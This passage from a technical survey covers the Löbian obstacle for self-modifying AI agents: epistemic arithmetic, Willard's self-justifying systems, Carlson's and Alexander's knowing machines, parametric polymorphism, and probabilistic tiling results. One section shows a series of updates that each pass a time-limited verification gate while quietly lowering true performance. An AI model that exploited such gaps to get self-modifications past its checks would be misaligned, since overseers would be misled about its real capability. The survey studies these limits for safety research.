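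PA□ has necessitation, distribution and the principle for "every", but not the consistency principle, since it refutes □⊥ → ⊥. If its base is sound, PA□ is also ω-consistent, which follows from the classification behind Weaver's second theorem. Suppose PA□ proved ¬P(n) for each number n. None of these theorems counts as false, and a statement about every number counts as false only if one of its instances does, so "for every n, ¬P(n)" does not count as false either. If PA□ also proved "some number has P", the two statements would imply 0 = 1, so 0 = 1 would not count as false, which contradicts the classification.

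The κ-equations destroy this property before any agent acts on them. The κ-system proves that some number equals κ₁, but it also proves, for each ordinary number, that this number does not equal κ₁. In a classical theory without an assertibility predicate, the defect could go unnoticed because no single proof combines all these theorems. In the κ-system, the jump axiom and the principle for "every" combine them inside the box, which makes 0 = 1 assertible.

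## Giving up expressive power

In the logics discussed so far, the agent can say of any sentence that it is provable, and the designer limits what follows from that. A designer can instead limit what the agent can say or prove about itself. The agent might be unable to speak of all provable sentences at once, to prove that very large numbers exist, or to know which program it is. Each limit allows some form of the reflection schema.

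### "Provable" as an operator

In PA, provability is a property of numbers, because each sentence is coded as a number. Stewart Shapiro, who much later constructed PA*, introduced epistemic arithmetic (EA) in 1985. EA instead adds an operator K to PA. Like "not", K goes in front of a formula to make a new formula. Kφ means that φ is provable, or knowable, in an informal sense. *Epistemic systems and Flagg and Friedman's translation* (2023) describes a later version by Leon Horsten, who splits K into two operators, one for "it is possible that" and one for "there is a proof that".

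EA has the axioms of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain K, and the four principles of S4: truth (Kφ → φ), distribution, positive introspection and necessitation. Montague's theorem shows that this combination would be inconsistent if K were a predicate. EA avoids the inconsistency because K is an operator on formulas, not a predicate of numbers, so Gödel's diagonal lemma does not apply to it.

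Deleting every K shows that EA is consistent. The four principles become trivial, and the other axioms become axioms of PA, so a proof of 0 = 1 in EA would turn into a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. This amounts to reading K as "it is true that". According to *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2001), a review of work by the logician Timothy Carlson, EA is itself a "knowing machine", so K can also mean "EA proves that". This reading suits an agent better, and all of EA's axioms are true on it.

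An agent that reasons in EA still has to approve a successor that does the same. Act(x) means that the successor takes the action numbered x, and Prov is the ordinary predicate for formal provability in EA.

1. Act(x) → Prov(Act(x) → G) (from the successor's code)
2. Prov(Act(x) → G) → K(Act(x) → G)
3. K(Act(x) → G) → (Act(x) → G) (truth)
4. Act(x) → G (lines 1 to 3)

K accepts formulas with variables, so line 3 covers every action in a single sentence. Line 2 is the difficulty. Weaver proved the corresponding claim about assertibility by induction on the lines of the successor's proof. Here the induction would need the statement "for every sentence A in the proof, KA", which EA cannot express because K applies to a sentence, not to a variable that stands for a sentence's code.

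EA has no other general way to prove line 2. If it proved Prov(0 = 1) → K(0 = 1), the truth axiom would give ¬Prov(0 = 1), which expresses the consistency of EA. This sentence does not contain K, so deleting K from its proof would leave a proof in PA, and PA would prove its own consistency. For the same reason, the agent cannot approve even a successor that reasons only in PA.

The designer could add line 2 as an axiom schema, but together with line 3 this gives the reflection schema for Prov. The reflection schema is safe if Prov means provability in PA, as in PA₁, but not if it means provability in the agent's own system.

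Another repair is to add a predicate that holds of the code of A exactly when KA holds. The agent could then quantify over all the sentences its successor proves. But if the predicate applies to all sentences, including those that contain it, the diagonal lemma applies to it too, and Montague's contradiction returns. If it applies only to sentences that do not contain it, the successor has to use a smaller language than its parent.

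Self-reference can also enter through the agent's description of the successor. Suppose the agent knows that the successor takes action a if and only if K(a → G). Then the agent can prove any goal G by the same five-line argument that ruled out contraction for sentences about actions, with K in place of □. The operator is safe only while the agent has no such equivalence among its premises, though knowing that the successor takes a *only if* K(a → G) is harmless.

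EA therefore passes the acceptance test for K, and the agent can use anything it knows. A notebook entry is less useful because it shows only that the agent once wrote down a proof, and the agent cannot infer K from that. EA fails the inheritance test at line 2. Every theorem of EA without K is also a theorem of PA, which makes EA reliable about arithmetic but also means that the agent gains no new licences.

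### Arithmetic without unlimited multiplication

Löb's proof takes for granted that the system can join proofs together and show that the results have codes. Dan Willard, of the State University of New York at Albany, spent decades on arithmetics that are too weak for this. The first of these systems appeared in 1993. Each has an axiom that refers to itself:

"There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one."

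In 1938, Stephen Kleene showed how to write an axiom that asserts the consistency of the system containing it. One can add such an axiom to any system, but the result is usually inconsistent, as it is for PA. Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) calls a system "self-justifying" if it is consistent and proves its own consistency.

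Willard's main systems have symbols for subtraction, division, maximum, logarithm, roots and counting binary digits, none of which yields a number larger than its inputs. They also have addition and doubling. They have no symbol for multiplication, but they can use division to state that z is the product of x and y. They can prove, for example, that x times y equals z exactly when y times x does, but not that every two numbers have a product.

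The restriction matters because multiplication produces large numbers much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, doubling twenty times gives a number with 22 binary digits, while squaring twenty times gives one with more than a million. Gödel's argument depends on a number that codes a proof about that same number. With squaring, a short proof can establish the existence of a number long enough to code that proof. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) uses this difference in growth to explain why the consistency axiom is safe with addition but not with multiplication.

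The method of proof also has to be weak. Willard uses semantic tableaux, which prove A by assuming ¬A and breaking it and the axioms into parts. The proof branches at each "or" and is complete when every branch contains a contradiction. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary logic, but they have no rule of modus ponens, so a proof can use the axioms but not earlier theorems. This is one reason Willard makes consistency an axiom instead of deriving it.

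Willard's system cannot prove in general the derivability condition called distribution, □(A → B) → (□A → □B). The condition is true of tableau proofs, because whatever follows from theorems has a tableau proof too. But the proof of B may be vastly longer than the proofs of A and A → B, and the system cannot prove that a number large enough to code it exists. An agent using Willard's system can still always reach B eventually, whereas an agent using Priest's logic may have A and "if A then B" without being able to conclude B.

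There is little room to strengthen these systems. Results by Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay show that if proofs may use modus ponens, a natural system that proves every number has a successor cannot prove its own consistency, even if it proves nothing stronger about growth. Willard found systems that verify their consistency for proofs with modus ponens, but they cannot prove that every number has a successor. For tableau proofs, a system can prove that addition is total and still verify its own consistency, but most systems that prove multiplication total cannot.

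### Excluded middle as a shortcut

Excluded middle plays no part in Löb's proof, but it can affect whether Willard's systems are consistent. Every sentence of the form A ∨ ¬A is already a theorem of the tableau method. In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Willard (2020) considers making these sentences axioms of the logic, which can be used at any point in a proof. The logic gains no new theorems, but the system becomes inconsistent if it proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication.

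This is because excluded middle can replace modus ponens. Given tableau proofs of A and of A → B, one can prove B as follows.

1. Assume ¬B.
2. Write down A ∨ ¬A, and split the proof into two branches.
3. On the branch with A, copy the proof of A → B. This branch now contains a contradiction, because A and ¬B are the assumptions that this proof refutes.
4. On the branch with ¬A, copy the proof of A, which refutes ¬A.

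The combined proof is only slightly longer than the other two together, so the system can now show that it has a code. This restores distribution, and a version of Gödel's theorem applies. The consistency axiom also changes meaning, because it now describes the method with the shortcut.

Willard found that excluded middle is safe as an axiom for sentences that a computer can check by a bounded search, but unsafe for sentences of the form "for every n there is an m such that...". He conjectures that it is safe for "every number has P", where a computer can check P. The boundary between safe and unsafe is the same for lemmas. In an intermediate method called Tab-1, a proof may quote earlier theorems of the forms "every number has P" and "some number has P", and the consistency axiom remains safe. Allowing one further level of lemmas makes it unsafe.

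### What a self-justifying agent can trust

A system's statement of its own consistency is only one instance of the reflection schema. Willard extends the systems to prove further instances for their own Tab-1 proofs. The table shows what the agent can infer once it knows that its successor has proved a licence in the same system.

| Form of the licence | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|
| A sentence that a computer can check by a bounded search | The licence is true |
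| "Some number has P" | The licence is true |
| "Every number has P" | P holds of every number that lies below the square root of some number |

Viewed from outside the agent's system, the restriction in the last row excludes nothing, because every number lies below the square root of some larger one. The agent can confirm this for any particular number, but to confirm it for all numbers at once, it would need to know that multiplication is total. Willard had shown earlier that essentially no system weaker than PA can prove the unrestricted version for all sentences of this form, and Löb's theorem rules out such a proof in PA and stronger systems.

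A goal such as "the world is not destroyed at any time" belongs in the last row. Fallenstein showed that consistency is enough for trust about such goals, but that argument does not work here. It requires the agent to prove that if the goal fails at some time, the successor's system contains a refutation, and the refutation's code may be too large for the agent to prove this. A goal with a fixed time limit, such as keeping the world safe for the next million years, belongs in the first row and causes no difficulty.

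The agent also trusts PA to a limited extent. For each sentence of the form "every number has P", Willard's basic system has an axiom stating that the sentence is true if PA proves it. The agent therefore knows every PA theorem of this form. It also knows that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

Willard's agent therefore passes the test of acceptance only in part, but it can use the schema wherever it accepts it. It passes the test of inheritance within the same limits, since its successor has the same axioms and method of proof. This is more than the agent in PA₁ can do, because here □ describes the agent's own system.

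The basic system is also reliable. Willard proves that if the axioms taken from PA are true, the whole system is consistent, which makes the consistency axiom true as well. If the axioms of the version with additional reflection are also true, then what the agents prove about the button must be true, as in the chain of 1-consistent theories. Some agent therefore fails to find the proof in time and presses the button, even though the agents seem free to procrastinate because "Some later agent presses the button" has the form in the second row.

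### Could such an agent verify a program?

Many safety properties of programs require that something never happen, such as a program writing outside its own memory. Such a property has the form "every number has P", so Willard's agent can prove it whenever PA can.

The agent has more trouble proving that a program finishes. "For every input, the program returns an answer" has the form that Willard's systems cannot safely use as a lemma. The claim that multiplication always gives a result is an example, so the agent cannot prove that a program for multiplying whole numbers of any length always returns an answer. If the agent codes a program's whole run as a single number in the usual way, it also cannot prove in general that a program finishes when its running time grows with the square of the input's length. The number coding the run would have so many digits that repeated addition cannot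 guarantee it exists.

Real processors avoid part of the difficulty because they work with numbers of limited length. Willard's systems can prove that floating-point multiplication with rounding always yields a result. They can prove the same for multiplication that returns the product in two halves, as many processors do, because each half fits in the space allotted to one input. Willard therefore argues that the restriction matters less to engineers than to mathematicians, and suggests that future AI systems would work more effectively if they had some awareness of their own consistency.

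Proof length is a more serious problem. Engineers verify large programs through lemmas about each component, and many of these lemmas state that a component returns a suitable output for every input. The agent would have to do without lemmas of this kind, which can make a proof enormously longer. For example, proving that a particular number with a million binary digits exists takes about a million doublings, whereas repeated squaring would take twenty steps. The Lean proof checker, which guards Amin's self-modifying interpreter, relies on a logic that has both modus ponens and total multiplication. An agent of Willard's kind might use Lean's results about programs, but it could not adopt Lean's logic and keep its consistency axiom.

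### Knowing that one is a machine, but not which

The operator K in EA is safe because EA does not connect it with any program. In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt asked how much of such a connection a knowing machine could learn. Consider two claims about a formula φ(x), such as "program x runs forever".

- K(there is a program e that lists exactly the numbers x for which Kφ(x))
- There is a program e such that K(e lists exactly the numbers x for which Kφ(x))

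The first claim is that the machine knows that some program produces its knowledge, and the second is that it knows which program. Reinhardt proved that the second claim is inconsistent with EA, because a machine that knows its own code can form Montague's sentence in ordinary arithmetic. He conjectured that the first claim is consistent with EA, and Carlson proved this in 2000.

Carlson's main obstacle was circularity. To show that every instance of Kφ → φ is true, one has to show that everything the machine can prove is true, but those instances are themselves among its axioms. Carlson avoided this by labelling each K with an ordinal, so that K with the label α means "follows from the axioms whose labels are below α". One can then prove the labelled axioms true by induction on the labels. A theorem about the structure of the ordinals shows that certain proofs with large labels can be rewritten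 with smaller ones. The labels therefore make no difference to what is provable at suitable levels, and one can erase them.

Alexander, who extended Carlson's method to several machines, points out that labelling changes the axioms, so an axiom stating a theory's exact code would become false once that theory was labelled. The method therefore suits a machine that knows it has some code but not which code.

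Philosophers have used the result to debate whether Gödel's theorems show that the human mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, adds truth and formal provability to EA and finds that the resulting framework contains no argument for this conclusion. An ideal reasoner can be a program and still know that its own reasoning is correct.

For an agent, however, this kind of ignorance is awkward. Suppose that Carlson's machine wants to build a copy of itself. If it knows that the copying process is faithful, it knows that the copy acts only on what it knows itself, so for each action x

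Act(x) → K(Act(x) → G)

and the truth axiom gives Act(x) → G. It can approve the copy in one step, without line 2 of the earlier argument. But it must not then read the copy's source code, because it would learn its own code and its system would become inconsistent. If it reads the code first, it must remain unsure whether the program is its own. It can know what is in the file or know that the file is a copy of itself, but it can't know both.

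Carlson's machine therefore passes the tests of acceptance and use for K. It passes the test of inheritance only for a successor it has not inspected, by relying on a premise about copying that it cannot check against the code. An agent that improves itself by editing its own program cannot work this way. The machine's arithmetic is reliable as long as such premises are true, but adding the premise that the copy acts *whenever* K(a → G) holds would bring back the contradiction described earlier.

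### Knowing the code, but not that the knowledge is true

Alexander's construction gives up expressive power instead. It uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can access its own code.

1. For each number n, let Σ(n) be a set of axioms that contains PA, the known logical truths, distribution and positive introspection for K, and the statement that program n lists exactly what the machine knows. If Σ(n) contains φ, it also contains Kφ. It does not contain Kφ → φ.
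2. There is a computable way to get from n to a program that lists everything provable from Σ(n).
3. By the recursion theorem, for some n this program lists exactly the same things as program n.
4. For that n, let K mean "provable from Σ(n)". The axiom about the machine's code is now true.

One can check the other axioms one at a time. No axiom says that the machine's knowledge is true, so there is no circularity to avoid and no need for ordinal labels. Once all the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them. Every instance of Kφ → φ therefore holds, but the machine does not know this. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* likewise notes that Carlson's proof took much more work because his machines had to know their own truthfulness.

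This machine can read a successor's source code. If the successor runs the same program, the machine can recognise that and prove that whenever program n lists Act(x) → G, the machine itself knows Act(x) → G. This is line 2 of the approval argument, which EA could not supply. The machine then fails at line 3, because it cannot infer Act(x) → G from K(Act(x) → G). Similarly, it can infer from an old notebook entry that it knows φ, but it cannot infer φ itself.

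The designer knows that K applies only to truths, and so could safely follow Weaver by letting the machine act on KA wherever A would license the action. This would not give the machine an endless line of successors, because each handover would add another K in front of the goal, as it added a box in Weaver's line. Without this change, the machine passes only the test of reliability and fails those of acceptance, use and inheritance.

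Alexander's ordered families of machines can combine the two trade-offs. In one version, each machine knows that its own knowledge is true and that it is a machine, but it knows the exact codes only of the machines below it in the order. It also knows that those machines are truthful. Such an agent can read and approve a successor's program as long as the successor is below it.

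## Limits that no change of logic removes, and the classical alternatives

Every proposal so far changes what the agent can infer or express. But a gate on self-modification must also be a program that halts, which limits what it can do in any logic. What the agent knows about its successor imposes another limit. Some researchers have therefore kept classical logic and changed something else, such as the form of the goal or the kind of confidence the agent needs.

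### No program accepts exactly the improvements

Moser and colleagues represent an agent and its proposed replacement as programs p and q. A program scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing p with q is an improvement if q scores higher. A gate V examines both programs and always returns "accept" or "reject". The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

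No gate is both sound and complete. To see why, let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that can read its own code and works as follows.

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts, output 0.
3. If V rejects, output 1.

Since V always finishes, q does too. If V accepts q, q scores 0, so V has accepted something that is not an improvement. If V rejects q, q scores 1, so V has missed an improvement.

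Moser and colleagues, who also formalised the proof in Lean, acknowledge that the theorem is close to Henry Rice's 1953 result that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. The new proof also constructs the program that defeats the gate, and a similar construction defeats a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Randomness does not help a gate that errs at most a third of the time, because a computer can calculate how likely the gate is to accept each update and so replace it with a deterministic gate. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

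The proof does not depend on how V reaches its verdict, so it holds for any of the logics discussed so far. Priest's theory Θ, for example, has a decision procedure and contains every truth of arithmetic. A gate could accept q whenever Θ contains the sentence "q scores higher than p". It would always finish and would never miss an improvement, so by the theorem it must accept some updates that are not improvements. A stricter gate that also required Θ not to contain the sentence's negation would accept only improvements, but it would have to miss some.

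*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves a related result about systems that can modify themselves without restriction. No program can decide, for every program that is now safe, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. According to the paper, this does not mean that such systems are unsafe. The result matters less to designers who can choose what to build, because they need one program with a safety proof, not a method that works for every program.

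### Tests with a time limit

An automatic gate can be sound and complete if the score has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The gate runs each of a fixed number of proposals for T steps and returns the first that scores higher than the current agent. The program q cannot defeat this gate because it would have to run the gate inside itself. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

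This guarantee covers only the bounded score, which has a time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the bounded score and lower the true score. In the six-task example below, the true score counts every task the program eventually gets right, and the bounded score counts only those it gets right in time.

| Program | Right in time | Right but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
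|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow correct answer and replaces another with a wrong one. The gate accepts all three updates, although the final program solves only half of what the original did. None of the programs refers to the gate or uses knowledge of it. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. But nobody has yet worked out how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapt to the testing schedule.

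Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes two kinds of progress that a rising score can conceal. An agent may find acceptable solutions more often without widening the range of tasks that its verifier can accept. Lu also sets out conditions that must hold before a successor's score counts as evidence that the successor will do better in use.

### Gates that miss some improvements

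The theorem allows a gate that is sound but not complete. One such gate accepts q only if q comes with a proof, in a fixed sound system, that q improves on p. Fallenstein and Soares's agent has a gate of this kind.

A proof-checking gate misses infinitely many improvements. Let q be a program that immediately outputs 1, so that q improves on p exactly when p never outputs 1 on input 0. If the system could prove every such improvement, a search through its proofs would eventually identify every program that never outputs 1 on input 0, and running the programs would identify the rest. Together, the two searches would solve a version of the halting problem, which no program can do. The system must miss infinitely many cases, because if it missed only finitely many, a designer could add them as axioms and none would be missed.

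This holds in any logic whose proofs a program can check, as long as the gate is sound. An agent can tolerate it, because missing an improvement leaves the agent no worse off. But an agent that wants to build a successor with the same gate has to prove that whatever the gate accepts is an improvement, which requires the reflection schema for sentences of the form "q improves on p". Moser and colleagues' theorems therefore do not settle the question that the weakened logics address.

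### Ranking agents by the ordinals they know

Alexander's argument that a trusted successor ranks below its builder does not rely on Löb's theorem. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander says that an agent X "totally endorses" an agent Y if two conditions hold.

- For every φ, X knows that if Y knows φ, then φ is true.
- For every property that a formula can express, X knows a program that lists exactly the numbers that Y knows to have it.

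The theorem assumes that each agent's knowledge is true, includes all logical truths, is closed under modus ponens, and can be listed by a program. Names are again programs that stand for ordinals, and a machine ranks just above all the ordinals it can name. The agents need to know only one principle about names: a program that prints only names is itself a name. The argument that X ranks above Y then takes four lines.

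1. Every program that Y knows to be a name is a name. (Y is truthful)
2. Program n prints exactly the programs that Y knows to be names. (Y's code)
3. Program n prints only names. (lines 1 and 2)
4. Program n is a name. (the principle about names)

Since n names Y's rank, X ranks higher. Alexander's agents do not need symbols for addition and multiplication, so the theorem does not depend on Gödel's method of self-reference.

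Alexander assumes classical logic, but X's four-line argument does not need excluded middle or positive introspection, and it uses each premise only once. An agent without contraction could therefore follow it too, a case that Alexander does not discuss. If this agent knew its own code and proved the full reflection schema for its own system, including the version with variables, it could take itself as Y and prove that n is a name. That would put n among the programs that n prints. But a program that prints itself names no ordinal, because that ordinal would have to be greater than itself. The agent would have proved a falsehood and so failed the test of reliability. An arithmetic without contraction can pass all four tests only if it keeps the agent from combining these premises, for example by leaving sentences about names out of the language.

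Some of the other agents avoid the argument because they lack one of its lines. Carlson's machine does not know its own code, so it lacks line 2. Willard's agent has reflection only for certain sentences of arithmetic, and arithmetic cannot define what it is to be a name, so the agent lacks line 1. Priest's agent lacks modus ponens, which it would need to get from line 3 to line 4.

A machine's rank measures only what the machine knows about ordinals. Alexander compares the rank to an IQ score, which also reduces many abilities to one scale. The agents are idealised, with unlimited time and no contact with the world. To apply the theorem to a real system, Alexander imagines ordering the system to state every fact it knows in the formal language and then cutting off its inputs. If Y has learned from the world since X built it, one can tell X what Y has observed.

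Alexander regards the theorem as a reason to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. This conclusion assumes that X knows Y is right about everything, including which programs are names. But to approve a successor, X only has to know that the successor's licences are true. If the licences do not mention names, X may lack line 1, and Y could then rank as high as X or higher.

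### Parametric polymorphism

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use a technique called parametric polymorphism to let a classical agent approve a successor with the same axioms. In a simple version, the agent reasons in a system T that consists of PA, a constant κ for an unspecified whole number, and the following axiom for every formula φ(κ), where □ means provability in T itself.

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

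By T's axioms, if κ is above 0, anything T proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Induction shows that these axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They hold trivially when κ is 0, so every theorem of T is true when κ is 0. This is what the axioms require when κ is 1, so they hold there too, and the same step leads from 1 to 2 and so on.

To use T, the designer has to include κ in the goal. Let G(κ) mean that nothing bad happens during the next κ steps, and suppose that each agent may take an action a once it has proved a → G(κ). M₁ considers using one harmless step to build M₂, which has the same axioms and the same rule for acting.

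1. If κ = 0, then G(κ) is true because there are no steps to consider.
2. If κ > 0, M₂ will take some action b for which T proves b → G(κ). By the axiom, b → G(κ − 1), so nothing bad happens for κ − 1 steps after M₂ takes over.
3. Adding the step that M₁ spent on building M₂ gives κ steps in which nothing bad happens, so G(κ) is true.

M₁ has proved its licence, and M₂ can approve M₃ by the same argument. Since κ could be any number, a proved licence means that nothing bad ever happens. T does not have the defect that made 0 = 1 assertible in Weaver's system, because ordinary numbers satisfy T's axioms but none satisfy Weaver's κ-equations.

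Löb's theorem still applies to T. When φ does not mention κ, T proves only that □φ → φ holds if κ > 0, and it cannot prove that κ > 0 because κ might be 0. The technique therefore works for goals that one can divide into steps. For a goal such as "somebody presses the button", M₁ can conclude only that the goal will be reached if κ is large enough, and each handover raises the required value of κ. According to *Tiling Agents*, an index of online posts on the subject, a 2014 post extended the technique to transfinite numbers.

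### Keeping the original checker

An agent does not need the reflection schema if its successor submits each proof for checking before acting. PA is enough for this, and the successor may find its proofs by any method or in any logic, as long as it submits them in a form the checker accepts. Amin's self-modifying interpreter uses Lean this way.

The disadvantage is that the system has to keep the checker. The designer can let the system replace it with a faster one if it proves that both accept exactly the same proofs, which it may be able to do by comparing their code. But if it must prove that the new checker will serve the goal, it again has to prove that whatever the checker accepts is true. A successor can therefore become much faster at finding and checking proofs without gaining the right to act on a stronger axiom. It also has to wait for approval before every action, which defeats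 much of the purpose of letting it act for itself.

Some researchers would be content to leave part of the system fixed. In an online discussion, one of them suggested to Demski that it might be easier to study systems that can become very powerful without changing their learning algorithm. Demski replied that designers who do not know which algorithms a system has learned cannot rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement.

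### Whether trust requires proof

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (Morgan Rogers, 2021) objects to the definition of trust that produces the obstacle. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's definition, an agent trusts another's reasoning only if it can prove that the other's conclusions will be true. Rogers argues that any agent that applies a logic L to its surroundings already assumes that the theorems of L are true when interpreted as intended. This assumption connects the symbols of L with the world, so it lies outside L and the agent need not prove it in L. A chess program, for instance, does not contain the assumption that its rules are the right ones. Rogers concludes that an agent that relies on its own proofs in L should rely equally on proofs in L from any other source.

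A commenter on the post asked Rogers what such an agent would do differently. If the agent does not use the assumption in its reasoning, it still finds no proof that building the successor is safe. If it does use the assumption, it in effect reasons in a stronger system, L′, which is L plus the statement that L is sound. The agent can then trust a successor that relies on L, but not one that relies on L′ as the agent does.

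Rogers answered that both agents could hold the assumption and still accept only proofs in L, so neither would have to vouch for L′. The commenter thought this restated the obstacle, because the agents would still be acting on more than they could endorse.

Rogers's proposal allows one handover, in which M₁ relies on the assumption to approve M₂, which acts only on proofs in L. But building M₃ is also an action, so M₂ would need a proof in L that whatever M₃ proves in L is true. The designer could exempt building a successor from the need for proof. That would permit the agents to do more, as Weaver's box rule does, but since they could not prove that the result is safe, the designer would have to guarantee it.

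### Probabilities in place of proofs

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility and do not have to prove that an action achieves the goal. Such an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents that reason this way would trust themselves.

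The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. It recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. For example, suppose someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that considers only its present situation refuses to pay after heads, so before the toss it has a reason to modify itself into one that would pay. An updateless agent already pays after heads, so it has no such reason to modify itself.

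UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and co-authors assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that does not, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying, since no realistic agent can work out all its responses in advance, and an agent that did would have no later decisions left to trust.

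UDT 1.0 chooses a response to one observation at a time, without knowing what it will choose in other situations, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a green or red button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice will probably be red, it presses red.

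The main theorem states that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given the five assumptions in the table.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it and then taking it anyway. |
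| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects "whichever later action is best" to be worth at least as much as the best specific action. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that is best on its own is also part of the best combination with a present action that modifies nothing. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0. |

The proof starts with a self-modification that would force some later action. By fairness, this is worth the same as taking some action now that modifies nothing, then taking the same later action. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best such pair. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than taking the best non-modifying action now, then whichever later action is best. The last two assumptions imply that the agent already expects to choose that later action, so forcing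 it gains nothing.

Demski et al. describe their results as "mathematical sketches". They regard the assumption of faith in joint argmax as a weakness, because it is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The assumption has much the same role as the reflection schema, since it guarantees that the agent's later judgement is good by its present standards. Löb's theorem does not rule out the assumption, but the paper does not construct a set of beliefs that satisfies it. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which require a theory of self-referential probability. The paper's theorem allows an agent to be indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it does not show that the agent will stay as it is.

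A more realistic agent would not know all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, allows for this by improving the probabilities over time. The earliest probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an updateless agent because it acts on its initial beliefs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) reports a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, and says this area has the clearest open problems. Demski also warns that researchers might solve all of them without learning much about when people can trust AI systems.

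*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption of faith in joint argmax. The agent may now expect less from its later choice than from the best specific action, provided the average shortfall approaches zero as it learns. The original theorem assumed in four places that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The new version replaces those four assumptions with one condition on how the agent assigns probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, by contrast, describes probabilistic reasoning as only a partial way around the obstacle.

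In the online discussion mentioned above, Demski describes losing interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the solutions look less suspicious. Demski also thinks it is better to prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties than to require a proof of safety for every action.

Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, as it does for FairBot, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's lemma, which has a short proof. By this lemma, a system that proves □(□A → A) → A also proves A.

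1. A → (□A → A) (logic)
2. □A → □(□A → A) (necessitation and distribution, from line 1)
3. □A → A (line 2 and the assumption)
4. □(□A → A) (necessitation, from line 3)
5. A (line 4 and the assumption)

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs neither a self-referential sentence nor positive introspection.
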